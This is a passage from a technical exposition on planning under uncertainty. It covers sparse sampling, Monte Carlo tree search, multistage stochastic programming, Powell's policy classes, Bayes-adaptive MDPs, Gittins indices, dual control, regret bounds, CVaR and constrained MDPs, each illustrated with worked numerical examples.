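A longer horizon corrects this, and so does a rough value estimate at the end of a short one. Suppose the owner looks only one period ahead but assumes that a Good machine will then be worth 70 and a Worn one 50. Running scores 4 + 0.9 × 50 = 49 and repairing scores −5 + 0.9 × 70 = 58, so the owner repairs, even though the estimate for Worn is too low by more than 14. Powell recommends combining lookahead with value estimates because the search can then be shorter and the estimates can be less accurate, since each further step of lookahead multiplies their errors by γ.

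### Sampling the future

A full lookahead tree has a branch for every action and every possible next state. *Sparse sampling*, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced in 1999, keeps every action but only a few randomly drawn next states. It needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The planner calls the simulator $C$ times for each action in the current state, repeats this in each sampled state, and stops after $H$ steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action in each state.

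With two actions, ten samples and three steps, this takes 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 calls, however many states the problem has. This is because the accuracy of a random sample, as in an opinion poll, depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If values lie between 0 and 100, an average of 10,000 sampled values has a standard error of at most 0.5 for any number of possible next states.

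The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards of up to 10, the planner must look 44 steps ahead before the discounted total of all later rewards is less than 1. With only ten samples per action, the last level of the tree would need about 10⁵⁷ calls.

No way of using the simulator avoids this growth in every problem. Suppose there are two actions at each step, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and only one of the about a billion sequences of thirty actions earns a reward. A planner with no other information has to try about half of the sequences on average to find it.

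Extra knowledge can shorten the search. *Heuristic search* uses an optimistic estimate of each state's value, one that is never too low. If the planner has a plan worth 60 and the optimistic estimate for another action is only 55, it can ignore everything that follows that action. Real-time dynamic programming, a method of this kind from the 1990s, simulates runs from the starting state, always takes the action that looks best, and applies Bellman's update only to the states it visits. As long as the goal remains reachable, the optimistic estimates guarantee that the method eventually acts optimally from the starting state, and it may never visit most of the other states.

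### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. *Monte Carlo tree search* runs one simulation at a time and uses the results to decide where to look next. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, the planner follows the tree built so far, choosing an action in each state by a selection formula.
2. On leaving the tree, it adds the new state.
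3. It estimates the value of that state, often by playing on with a simple or random policy, a step known as a *rollout*.
4. It updates the average result of every action taken on the way.

Powell credits Rémi Coulom with the name and a 2005 paper by Hyeong Soo Chang and others with the idea. The usual selection formula, called UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

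Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose a state has had 100 visits, and results range from 0 to 1:

| Action | Trials | Average result | Score with $c$ = 1 | Score with $c$ = 0.5 |
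|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

With $c$ = 1, the planner tries C, the action with the worst record, because ten trials give only a rough estimate of its value. If C's average stays at 0.35, the planner tries it six times in a row before its bonus shrinks enough that the planner switches to B. With $c$ = 0.5, the planner tries A first. When time runs out, the planner usually takes the action with the most trials.

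The bonus ensures that the planner keeps trying every action, so with unlimited time it finds the best one. But the time needed can be enormous. Suppose a game has ten steps, and the player can stop or go on at each. Stopping at the first step earns a reward of 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, while going on all ten times earns 1. Until the search reaches the end, going on looks worse than stopping at once. Under the formula, the number of times an action that looks worse is tried grows only with the logarithm of the total number of trials. The second step therefore gets roughly the logarithm of the first step's visits, the third step the logarithm of that, and so on.

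Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos proved in 2007 that, in games of this kind, the number of simulations the formula needs to find the best ending can grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the game. Yet this game has only eleven endings, and a planner that checked them all would finish immediately. Monte Carlo tree search works well when early results are a fair guide to results deeper in the tree, and badly when reaching a good outcome requires a series of moves that look poor.

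### From Go to web pages

The method became famous through Go, where AlphaGo used it in 2016 to beat one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaZero (2017), learned Go, chess and shogi entirely by playing against itself. It replaced random rollouts with a neural network that estimated the value of each new position and suggested promising moves. The search improved on the network's suggestions, and the network was then trained to imitate the search, in a cycle resembling policy iteration. AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to simulate moves. MuZero (2019) learned its own transition model, which predicted rewards, values and good moves but was not trained to reproduce the board. It matched AlphaZero in the board games and also learned to play Atari video games without being given their rules.

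The simplest language-model agents read what has happened so far and write the next action, with no separate search. Others add a tree search over actions, with a language model scoring the results. On a website, such an agent clicks through several options and then resets the site to try others, but it cannot reset the site once a click has placed an order.

WebDreamer, a web agent that Yu Gu and co-authors published in 2025, uses the language model as its transition model instead. For each candidate action, the model describes the page that would probably follow and scores how much closer that page is to the goal. The agent takes the action with the best score, looks at the real page and repeats the process. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on copies of shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The agent completed roughly 18% of the tasks without planning, 24% with imagined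 pages and 26% with tree search on the sites themselves, so imagined pages provided most of the benefit of real ones. Tree search also took several times as long. The gain from planning could be larger or smaller with newer models, which are much stronger.

### One forecast or many scenarios

Engineers and logistics companies were planning and replanning long before these programs. *Model predictive control* usually replaces every uncertain quantity with a forecast and, before each action, finds the best plan for that single future. Powell, in *Sequential Decision Analytics*, calls this kind of lookahead easily the most widely used strategy in transport and logistics. A navigation app, for example, plans a whole route from predicted travel times, then revises it on the way.

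*Multistage stochastic programming* represents possible futures as a tree of scenarios and optimises the decisions in all of them together. Büyüktahtakın explains the *non-anticipativity* constraint, which requires that if two scenarios share the same history up to some point, the decisions up to that point must be the same in both. Without it, the plan could include preparations for a storm that nobody has forecast yet. The method handles budgets, capacities and whole-number decisions well, but the tree grows quickly. Ten outcomes at each of five stages make 100,000 scenarios.

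A common shortcut is the *two-stage* model, in which the planner makes the first decision under uncertainty and then learns everything else at once. This keeps the number of scenarios from multiplying from stage to stage, but it lets later decisions use information the planner would not yet have.

| Method | Uncertainty within the horizon | What later decisions can react to |
|---|---|---|
| model predictive control, usual form | none, only a forecast | nothing |
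| two-stage stochastic programming | a set of scenarios | the entire scenario, including its future |
| multistage stochastic programming | a tree of scenarios | what has happened so far |
| sparse sampling | random next states for every action | the state reached |
| Monte Carlo tree search | random next states, mostly for promising actions | the state reached |

A small example shows how much a planner can lose by making these assumptions. The owner of a full battery can sell its contents in any one of three hours. The price will be 10 or 80 in the second hour and 0 or 100 in the third, with all four combinations equally likely. How high must the first hour's price be for the owner to sell immediately?

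- **One average future.** The forecasts are 45 and 50, so waiting seems to be worth 50.
- **Decisions that react to prices as they appear.** In the second hour, the owner sells if the price is 80 and otherwise waits for an average of 50. Waiting is worth (80 + 50)/2 = 65, which is the correct value.
- **Two stages.** If the owner learned both later prices after the first hour, the best price would be 80, 100, 10 or 100. Waiting seems to be worth 72.5.

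At a price of 60, the planner that considers only the average future sells, although waiting is worth 65. Its forecast is right on average but leaves out the chance to take a high price and decline a low one. Replanning doesn't help, because the electricity has already been sold. At a price of 70, the two-stage planner waits, although waiting is still worth only 65. Like QMDP in the tiger problem, it overvalues waiting because it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after one step.

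Both planners solve their own models perfectly. Powell complains that even leading researchers confuse an optimal solution to such a model with an optimal policy. He separates the *lookahead model*, which the planner solves at each step, from the *base model*, the simulator or real system in which the policy is used. Powell (2018) lists five ways in which the lookahead model simplifies the base model: it shortens the horizon, merges stages, samples the outcomes, uses coarser steps and leaves out variables. In his review of the same year, he notes that researchers have paid almost no attention to how much harm these simplifications do.

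### Powell's four classes

Anyone choosing a planning method therefore has to compare policies in the base model, and Powell argues that people usually compare too few. He sorts all policies into four classes:

| Class | Powell's name | How it chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct rule | policy function approximation | applies a formula or rule to the state | charge the battery below one price, discharge above another |
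| tuned optimisation model | cost function approximation | solves a simplified problem with adjusted costs or limits | assign drivers to loads, with a bonus for loads that have waited |
| value-function method | value function approximation | adds an estimated value of the next state to the immediate reward | release stored energy if it earns more now than its estimated future value |
| lookahead | direct lookahead approximation | plans explicitly over several steps | navigation app, scenario tree, tree search |

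Direct rules and tuned models contain numbers that the planner has to set, such as the two battery prices or the size of the bonus. The planner simulates the policy with different numbers and keeps those that do best on average. Value-function methods and lookahead instead estimate what a decision will lead to. Many practical policies combine classes. Monte Carlo tree search can combine all four, since it is a lookahead that can use a simple rule for its rollouts, an adjustable bonus for choosing actions, and value estimates where the tree ends.

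Tuning can improve a lookahead model without making it more complicated. In one of Powell's examples, a battery operator plans with a forecast of wind power but multiplies the forecast for each future hour by a factor. Tuning these factors in simulation can make the policy rely less on distant forecasts. The optimisation problem remains an ordinary linear program. Airlines do something similar when they add slack to their schedules.

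The best class of policy depends on the data. Suppose the first price in the three-hour example is 60. In one version, the owner has only the average forecasts of 45 and 50. In the other, prices vary just as much, but the owner receives an exact forecast each morning.

| Policy | Average income, average forecasts | Average income, exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| sell at the first price above 65, or in the last hour | 65 | 65 |
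| values stored by hour and current price | 65 | 65 |
| lookahead using the forecast | 60 | 85 |
| lookahead that sells only if the price beats every later forecast by 15 | 65 | 85 |

The simple rule ignores forecasts, so it beats lookahead when they are poor and loses badly when they are good. The value function would also earn 85 with exact forecasts if the state included them, but the table would be larger. The margin of 15 makes up for the missing option value in the first version and does no harm in the second, where price differences are large.

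Powell and Meisel (2016), in *Tutorial on Stochastic Optimization in Energy-Part II*, carried out a larger test of this kind. Their system has a wind farm, a connection to the grid with volatile prices, a demand for power and a battery. They tested five variations of the problem. Each of the four classes did best on one variation, and the fifth variation showed the benefit of a hybrid. They designed the variations to produce this result, so the experiment shows that no class is always best, but not how often each one is best in practice.

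Results for value functions were less favorable in other storage experiments. *Least squares policy iteration with instrumental variables vs direct policy search* (2020) compared two ways of setting the weights in a value function, using storage problems with known optimal solutions. Searching directly for the weights that gave the best simulated policy worked better than fitting them to estimated values by approximate policy iteration. The paper also reports that approximate value iteration had succeeded only where its users could exploit convexity.

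Such structure helps, for example, when a blood bank decides each week which units of blood to use and which to keep. Each additional unit in stock is worth less than the one before. In Powell's method, a linear program allocates the week's blood and also shows what one more unit of each type would have been worth. The planner uses these values to correct the estimated slope of the value function at the current stock level. Since the slopes must fall as the stock rises, one observation also limits what they can be at other levels, whereas a general-purpose approximation would have to learn the slope at each level separately.

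Powell calls the four classes universal, which is true because they are so broad that few conceivable policies could fall outside them. A direct rule can be any function from states to actions that doesn't solve an optimisation problem, and the other three classes cover the policies that do. He acknowledges that choosing a class doesn't solve a problem, since each contains a huge range of methods. The classification is more useful as a checklist for people trained in only one tradition. Powell believes that people handle most real problems with direct rules and tuned models, while academic research concentrates on value functions and lookahead, but he gives no count to support this.

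### Is the MDP a good modelling language?

Powell's framework also includes a different way of writing down the problem. Besides objecting that transition matrices are almost never computable, Powell criticises the standard MDP definition on three grounds:

- It names a set of states and a set of actions, but not the variables that make them up. Knowing that a problem has a million states tells a programmer nothing about what to store.
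- It hides the random information inside the transition probabilities. A taxi company's next state depends on which customers call in the next fifteen minutes. Computing one transition probability means adding up all the combinations of calls that lead to the same state, while simulating one step requires only one combination.
- It specifies a reward for each step but doesn't state the objective as a search over policies.

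Powell's alternative, close to the notation of control theory, lists the state variables, decision variables, incoming information, transition function and objective. The battery system, for example, has five flows of energy, from the grid and the wind farm to the battery and to the customers, and from the battery to the customers. With ten levels for each flow, an MDP's action set could have up to 100,000 entries. Powell's version has five variables and a few constraints, which a linear program can handle directly. He adds that researchers in reinforcement learning often state an MDP and then program a transition function anyway, so the published model doesn't match the software.

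An MDP defines a problem without prescribing how to store it. A transition function and a distribution for its random input determine the transition probabilities, even if nobody ever computes them. Sparse sampling, for example, uses only a simulator, yet its guarantee covers any discounted MDP with bounded rewards. Factored MDPs also list their variables. A starting distribution and a discount factor define the objective, which is the expected total reward that the best policy maximises. Leaving out the details of the application also allows a single proof to cover machines, aircraft and board games.

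This reply works better for theory than for practice. Someone building a planner for the battery still has to write down the five flows and their limits, and the MDP definition doesn't help with that. Büyüktahtakın, who treats the MDP as a convenient special case of a more general model, likewise finds it restrictive for problems with complicated constraints, whole-number decisions and explicitly linked scenarios.

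## Acting while the model is still being learned

The methods described so far need a transition table or at least a simulator. The owner of a new type of machine may have neither, and must find out how fast it wears by running it. If the planner treats the unknown probabilities as a hidden part of the state, the problem becomes a POMDP, so it doesn't require a new theory, and the value of exploration can be computed in principle.

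### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Suppose the owner can see the machine's condition but doesn't know the probability that a Good machine wears out in a run, and at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a Good machine has worn out in $w$ of $n$ runs, the chance of wear in the next such run is $(w+1)/(n+2)$ by Bayes' theorem. For example, if two of eight runs caused wear, the chance is 0.3. The state in the owner's decision problem now consists of the machine's condition, the number of runs that caused wear and the number that didn't.

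A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* extends this to any unknown transition model. Its states are pairs $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the visible state and $b$ is a probability distribution over the possible models. Write $P_b$ for the transition probabilities averaged over $b$, and $b'$ for the updated belief after a move from $s$ to $s'$. The Bellman equation is then

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', b') \Big\}.$$

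A policy that solves it is *Bayes-optimal*. As with listening in the tiger problem, exploring needs no separate rule.

Michael Duff worked out this construction, in which counts are part of the state, in 2002. According to *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the new state space is exponentially larger than the original. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example from language model training, where a planner divides a budget of $N$ generated answers among $B$ prompts. There are on the order of $N^{2B}$ belief states. With 16 answers, that is about 65,000 for two prompts and 10¹⁹ for eight.

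Problems with a single unknown quantity are much easier. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a company that tests a drug of unknown efficacy. After each trial, the company chooses the size of the next one or gives up. The state consists of two numbers describing the belief and the money spent so far, and dynamic programming finds the best strategy. In simulations with data on antibiotics, sequential trials with a partial public subsidy raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials.

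### What a first try is worth

Suppose a player chooses between two options at every step, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The known option gives a reward of 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. The unknown option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The player considers all values of that probability equally likely, so the expected reward on the first try is 0.5.

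If the first try succeeds, the expected payoff rises to 2/3, so keeping the option forever is worth 6.67. If it fails, the player can return to the known option, which is worth 6. Trying once is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.67 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.2.

| Plan | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|
| always use the unknown option | 5.0 |
| always use the known option | 6.0 |
| try the unknown option once and keep it only after a success | 6.2 |
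| best plan | 6.39 |
| learn the true probability for free, then choose | 6.8 |

The best plan keeps learning after the first success. If a failure follows, the expected payoff returns to 0.5, but trying again is still worth slightly more than giving up (6.11 against 6). The last row is an upper limit because a Bayes-optimal player can't expect to do better than one who knows the model, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out.

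A Bayes-optimal policy explores only as far as exploring raises the expected return, as *VariBAD* (2019) points out. If the known option gave a reward of 0.75, the player should therefore never try the unknown one, despite knowing just as little about it.

### The Gittins index

The player is indifferent between the known option and the unknown one when the known option pays about 0.703 per step. This break-even payment is the unknown option's *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins.

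| Results so far | Expected payoff | Gittins index at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.703 |
| one success | 0.67 | 0.800 |
| one failure | 0.33 | 0.500 |
| one of each | 0.50 | 0.635 |

The first and last rows have the same expected payoff, but the last has a lower index because the player has less left to learn.

Problems with several such options are called *multi-armed bandits*, after slot machines. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) recounts that Bellman found an index for the case of one unknown option in the 1950s, and that researchers long considered the general problem intractable. Gittins and David Jones then proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. With ten options and 100 possible beliefs about each, the full problem has 10²⁰ states, whereas computing the indices takes ten separate calculations with 100 states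 each.

Richard Weber's proof shows why the problem splits up in this way. Suppose a casino charges a fee for each use of an option, equal to the option's index, so that the player can just break even. If later results are so bad that the player would rather stop, the casino lowers the fee to the new index. The fees for an option then never rise, and under any policy the player earns no more on average than they pay in fees. An option's fees depend only on its own results, because nothing happens to it while the player uses another.

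Because of discounting, the total fees are largest when the highest fees come first, and always choosing the option with the highest index produces that order. A player who does this also breaks even exactly, because they never leave an option while its prospects are better than its fee. The player's rewards therefore equal the largest possible total of fees, which no policy's rewards can exceed.

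### When the index is no longer optimal

The proof fails if options change while the player isn't using them. Suppose one repair crew serves a hundred machines, which wear out whether the crew is there or not. Peter Whittle called such problems *restless bandits* and proposed an index for them in the 1980s. The break-even cost of repairing a Worn machine was about 15.29, so an owner who pays 5 for the repair itself would pay up to 10.29 more for the crew's visit. This extra amount is the machine's Whittle index, and the crew visits the machine with the highest index.

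This rule is only a heuristic. Niño-Mora reports that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard even when nothing is random, and that some restless options have no well-defined index. Whittle conjectured that the rule becomes nearly optimal when there are many options and the crew can serve a fixed share of them. Weber and Gideon Weiss proved this in 1990 under an additional condition, and showed that the conjecture can fail without that condition.

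The proof also fails if trying one option reveals something about another, or if the player can use an option in several ways. Even so, *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) recommends the index as a design principle, in which each uncertain option is compared with an equally good certain one. In the paper's main example, a player already has a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each, but can keep only one prize. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

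If the player could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6. But the second box has the higher index, 13 against 12, so the player should start with it. Opening the second box, and then the first only if the second is empty, gives an expected result of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

*Bayesian optimisation*, the search for the best settings of an expensive process, resembles this problem, except that each test also reveals something about similar settings. This means the index is no longer optimal, but Scully and Terenin report that it matched or beat most competing methods in benchmark tests. They also describe using it to reduce very long waits in queues, with a discount factor above 1 so that a job becomes more urgent the longer it waits. Both helped develop these methods, so independent comparisons would be useful. *Efficient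 Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies the same idea to deciding which further tests of language models are worth their cost.

### Steering and probing at once

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced *dual control*, in which an input both steers a system and probes it. A helmsman's corrections do both when the rudder's effect is unknown. Suppose the helmsman sees the position $x$, and a correction $u$ moves the ship by $bu$, where $b$ is unknown but believed to be normally distributed with mean μ = 1 and variance σ² = 4.

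Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compare two simple rules for such a system. With the ship's costs, they are

$$u = -\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2}\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = -\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2+\sigma^2}\,x.$$

The first rule treats the estimate as the truth and corrects half of the deviation. The second allows for the uncertainty and corrects only a sixth, which is optimal if only the next position matters. But small corrections also provide little information about $b$. If the waves have variance 1, a correction $u$ reduces the variance of $b$ from σ² to σ²/(1 + u²σ²). At $x$ = 1, the first rule reduces it from 4 to 2 and the second only to 3.6. If the variance were 100, the second rule would correct less than 1% of the deviation and leave the variance above 99. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*, because the controller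 hardly acts and so learns very little.

When there are two steps to plan for, a larger first correction can be worthwhile because it makes the second one more accurate. Even this small problem has no exact formula for the best correction, so Klenske and Hennig computed it by sampling.

*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) points out that a nearly optimal rule can also hide information the controller needs. Suppose the helmsman always corrects 0.618 of the deviation and sees it shrink to 0.382 of its size, apart from the effect of the waves. Without corrections, the ship may hold its position, with $b$ = 1, or drift 31% further off course at each step, with $b$ = 1.5. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, and only a different correction can distinguish them.

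In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) give firmer foundations for one special case, a system whose output is a linear function of the controls with unknown coefficients. The usual contraction argument fails here because costs have no upper limit. They restore it by measuring errors relative to one plus the expected squared size of the coefficients. No action changes this quantity on average, because the current belief is the average of the possible later ones. They prove that Bellman's equation has a unique solution among cost functions that grow no faster than this quantity, and that value and policy iteration converge to it. Their proof replaces normally distributed noise with a discrete version, and nobody has yet determined how much this changes the best policy.

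In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit rule with a worst-case guarantee for systems with one control whose effect is unknown, possibly including its direction. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller stayed inactive for three steps, while exploring wasn't worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step, which quickly revealed the effect. Once the controller has enough data, it uses its estimate as if it were exact.

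### Reinforcement learning as approximate planning

Most reinforcement learning algorithms simplify the Bayes-adaptive problem or drop the belief. *Model-based* methods estimate a transition model and plan with it. In the simplest version, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes, the planner solves an MDP with the average model under the current belief, acts, updates the belief and plans again. Each plan does not account for later changes in the belief. In the two-option example, this planner compares 0.5 with 0.6, so it never tries the unknown option.

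Designers therefore add a rule that makes the agent explore. One such rule gives a bonus to actions with few trials, as in Monte Carlo tree search. Another, *Thompson sampling*, draws one model at random from the belief and takes the best action in that model. In the example, it tries the unknown option first with probability 0.4, the chance that a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.6. VariBAD comes closer to the full solution by training a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns how to explore a new one.

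*Model-free* methods such as Q-learning store estimates of the values of actions but no transition model. Each update resembles a step of value iteration, but uses only the next state that occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states. If the owner's estimates are correct, running a Good machine gives a target of 79.4 when it stays Good and 68.0 when it wears out. These outcomes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the average target is 77.1, which is the correct value. The algorithm moves its estimate a small part of the way towards each target, so the random differences tend to cancel out.

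Q-learning doesn't need to store or solve a model. However, if repairs became cheaper, a model-based planner could recompute its policy at once, while Q-learning would have to update its values through further experience. Basic Q-learning also doesn't track how uncertain its estimates are. Designers usually make it explore by choosing some actions at random.

### A bound on the cost of exploring

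*Regret* is the expected reward a learner loses by not using the best option from the start. Suppose the player now values rewards equally across all $T$ steps. The player uses the unknown option as long as its average payoff over $n$ trials, plus a margin of $\sqrt{\ln T / n}$, is at least 0.6, then switches permanently to the known option.

By a standard inequality for averages, the true probability stays within this margin of the observed average throughout, except with probability at most $2/T$. If the unknown option is better, the player then never leaves it and has no regret. If it is worse by Δ, the player leaves once the margin is below Δ/2, after about $4\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials. Each trial loses Δ on average, so the regret is at most about $4\ln T/\Delta$. It also can't exceed $\Delta T$. The smaller of these two limits is largest when they are equal, which gives

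$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{T \ln T}$$

up to a small constant. For 10,000 steps this is about 607, or 0.06 per step. For a million steps it is less than 0.008 per step.

The same approach works for MDPs, where each action in each state gets its own margin. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls an exploration bonus valid if, with high probability, it is large enough to keep the estimated values from being too low. The regret of well-known algorithms of this kind grows with the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of states and actions. The paper also finds that, when the reward function is fixed, rewarding the learner for gaining information gives no better bound than counting visits.

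A Bayes-optimal player with γ = 0.9 has no such guarantee. After a first failure, the index of the unknown option is 0.5, so the player returns to the known option and never learns more. If the true probability is 0.9, this happens one time in ten, and the player then loses an average of 0.3 per step forever. This is reasonable for an impatient player, because distant losses hardly count. At γ = 0.99, the index after one failure is about 0.70, and the player tries again. For normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the index approaches an upper confidence bound as γ approaches 1.

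### A wrong prior, or no correct model

The value of a Bayes-optimal policy is an average over the prior, as Artola Velasco and colleagues prove for their drug trials, so it is not a guarantee for any particular true model. Suppose the player starts with a slightly pessimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen one failure. The index is then 0.5, so the player never tries the unknown option and never gets evidence that could correct the prior. If the true probability is 0.9, the player earns 6 instead of 9. An overly optimistic prior does less lasting damage, because it leads to trials that reveal the mistake.

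More data doesn't always help if the player's set of models leaves out the true one. Suppose the known option pays 0.6, and the player believes that the unknown option pays with probability 0.2 or 0.7, when the true probability is 0.5. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the evidence favours 0.7 over 0.2 by about 800,000 to 1. The player keeps choosing the unknown option, expecting 0.7 per trial but averaging 0.5, and further trials only make the player more certain of 0.7.

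The confidence rule handles this case correctly because it relies on the observed average. Over 10,000 steps, a player following it would almost certainly abandon the option within about 3,700 trials. But the rule assumes the probability never changes. If the option paid off 40% of the time at first and 90% later, the player might leave before the improvement and never find out.

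## Risk, constraints and distrust of the model

The planners described so far maximise expected total reward, using probabilities from a model or a prior. But the owner of a machine may dislike returns that vary a lot, may have to keep a second quantity, such as pollution, below a limit, or may not trust the probabilities. Each concern changes the MDP in a different way, and Bellman's recursion no longer holds after some of the changes.

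### Exponential utility

A cautious owner can judge a plan by the expected utility of its total reward $X$. With the utility function $-e^{-\lambda X}$, where a larger λ means more caution, the plan is as good as a sure payment of

$$C(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big].$$

Decision analysts call this amount the certain equivalent, which is unrelated to certainty equivalence in control. At λ = 0.5, a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth only 1.37.

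This utility function keeps the recursion. If the owner also receives a sure reward $r$, the factor $e^{-\lambda r}$ moves outside the expectation, so $C(r + X) = r + C(X)$. The owner can also take the expectation in stages, first over what follows each next state and then over the next states. Without discounting, the value with $k$ periods left is therefore

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\lambda V_{k-1}(s')} \Big\}.$$

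Ronald Howard and James Matheson published this approach in 1972. Rosas and colleagues note that, apart from the plain expectation, only exponential utilities fit additive rewards in this way, so a model with logarithmic utility must include wealth in the state.

With three periods left and no discounting, an owner who cares only about the average repairs a Worn machine, because repairing is worth 13.8 and running is worth 12. An owner with λ = 0.5 values repairing at only 11.86, because the repaired machine may wear out again at once. This owner therefore keeps running the machine, and repairs it only if at least four periods remain. With three periods left, the two actions tie at λ = (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46.

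Discounting complicates the recursion because the best action can then depend on the date as well as the state. A reward $t$ periods away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so the owner treats risks at that date as if λ were $\gamma^t\lambda$. At γ = 0.9, this is about an eighth of λ after twenty periods. Applying the same λ to the discounted value at every step restores a stationary policy, but that policy no longer maximises the expected utility of the discounted total.

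### The average of the worst outcomes

Exponential utility is hard to explain to a manager who wants to know how bad things could get. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) measures this more directly. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at 10% it is the average of the worst tenth. The coin game in which the principle of optimality failed used CVaR at 50%.

In that game, the player gets 60 if the first toss is tails. If it is heads, the player can take a sure 40 or toss again for 30 or 100. Planning to toss again scores higher at the start, but taking the sure 40 scores higher once heads has come up.

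The player's taste for risk has not changed. At the start, a result of 30 occurs in only a quarter of cases, so the worst half also includes some results of 60. After heads, results of 30 make up the whole worst half.

A contract can bind the player to the original plan, but the player will want to break it just when it is needed. Without a contract, a player who expects to take the sure 40 values the game at only 40 at the start, instead of 45.

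Another repair gives the later decision-maker a target. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $z$, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall, and ordinary dynamic programming can do this if the state includes how much of the target remains. In the coin game, a player with a target of 60 keeps to the original plan. Tracking the remaining target makes the state space larger. With 1,000 states and 200 levels for the remaining target, the table has 200,000 entries for each period. One backward pass solves the problem for every starting target on the grid, and the planner picks the best one.

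A fix that needs less computation is to apply CVaR separately at every step, to the value of the next state. This gives a consistent recursion without enlarging the state, but the policy becomes more cautious as the steps compound. If each step averages over the worst tenth of outcomes, two steps together count only 1% of outcomes, and ten steps can count only histories with a total probability of one in ten billion.

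For the ageing machine, applying the rule at every step leads to the worse policy even by the measure the rule was meant to approximate. A Good machine wears out with probability 0.2, so the worst tenth of its possible next states consists entirely of wear. With γ = 0.9, an owner who follows the rule therefore plans as if each run will certainly wear the machine out, and never repairs it. Starting from a Good machine, the worst tenth of the totals then averages 46, because the machine wears out in the first run one time in five. If the owner always repairs, the totals have a mean of 77.1 and a standard deviation of 9.7. Their worst tenth averages at least 47.9, because the worst tenth of any distribution averages no less than the mean minus three standard deviations.

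### Limits on a second cost

A *constrained MDP* adds a second running cost and limits that cost's expected discounted total. ACAS X's developers dealt with unwanted alerts by adjusting a penalty until the number of alerts was acceptable. With a constrained MDP, the designer sets the limit directly and the solver finds the penalty.

Suppose the owner of a Good machine must keep the expected discounted number of repairs at or below 1, perhaps because mechanics are scarce. There are two deterministic stationary policies: always repairing, for which this number is 1.53, and never repairing, for which it is 0. Only never repairing meets the limit, and its value is 61.4.

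The discounted visit counts show that the owner can do better. The possible counts form a line segment between those of the two policies, and the limit cuts the segment about two thirds of the way towards always repairing. There, the counts are 6.79 for running a Good machine, 2.21 for running a Worn one and 1 for repairing, which gives a total reward of 67.9 + 8.9 − 5 = 71.7. The owner can produce these counts by repairing a Worn machine with probability 1/(1 + 2.21), or about 0.31, in each period. No policy of any kind can do better within the limit, because every policy's counts satisfy the same flow equations.

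A limit can cut off the best corner of the polytope, which is a deterministic policy, and create new corners along the edges, where policies randomise. But with $N$ states and $K$ limits, a corner has at most $N + K$ positive counts. Every visited state has at least one of them, so at most $K$ states need a random choice. With a thousand states and two limits, for example, a policy at a corner randomises in at most two states.

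Each discounted repair adds 10.29 to the total in this example, which is also the most the owner would pay for a visit by the repair crew, and for the same reason. If each repair cost 10.29 more, repairing and running would tie, and the owner could mix the two until the limit was just met.

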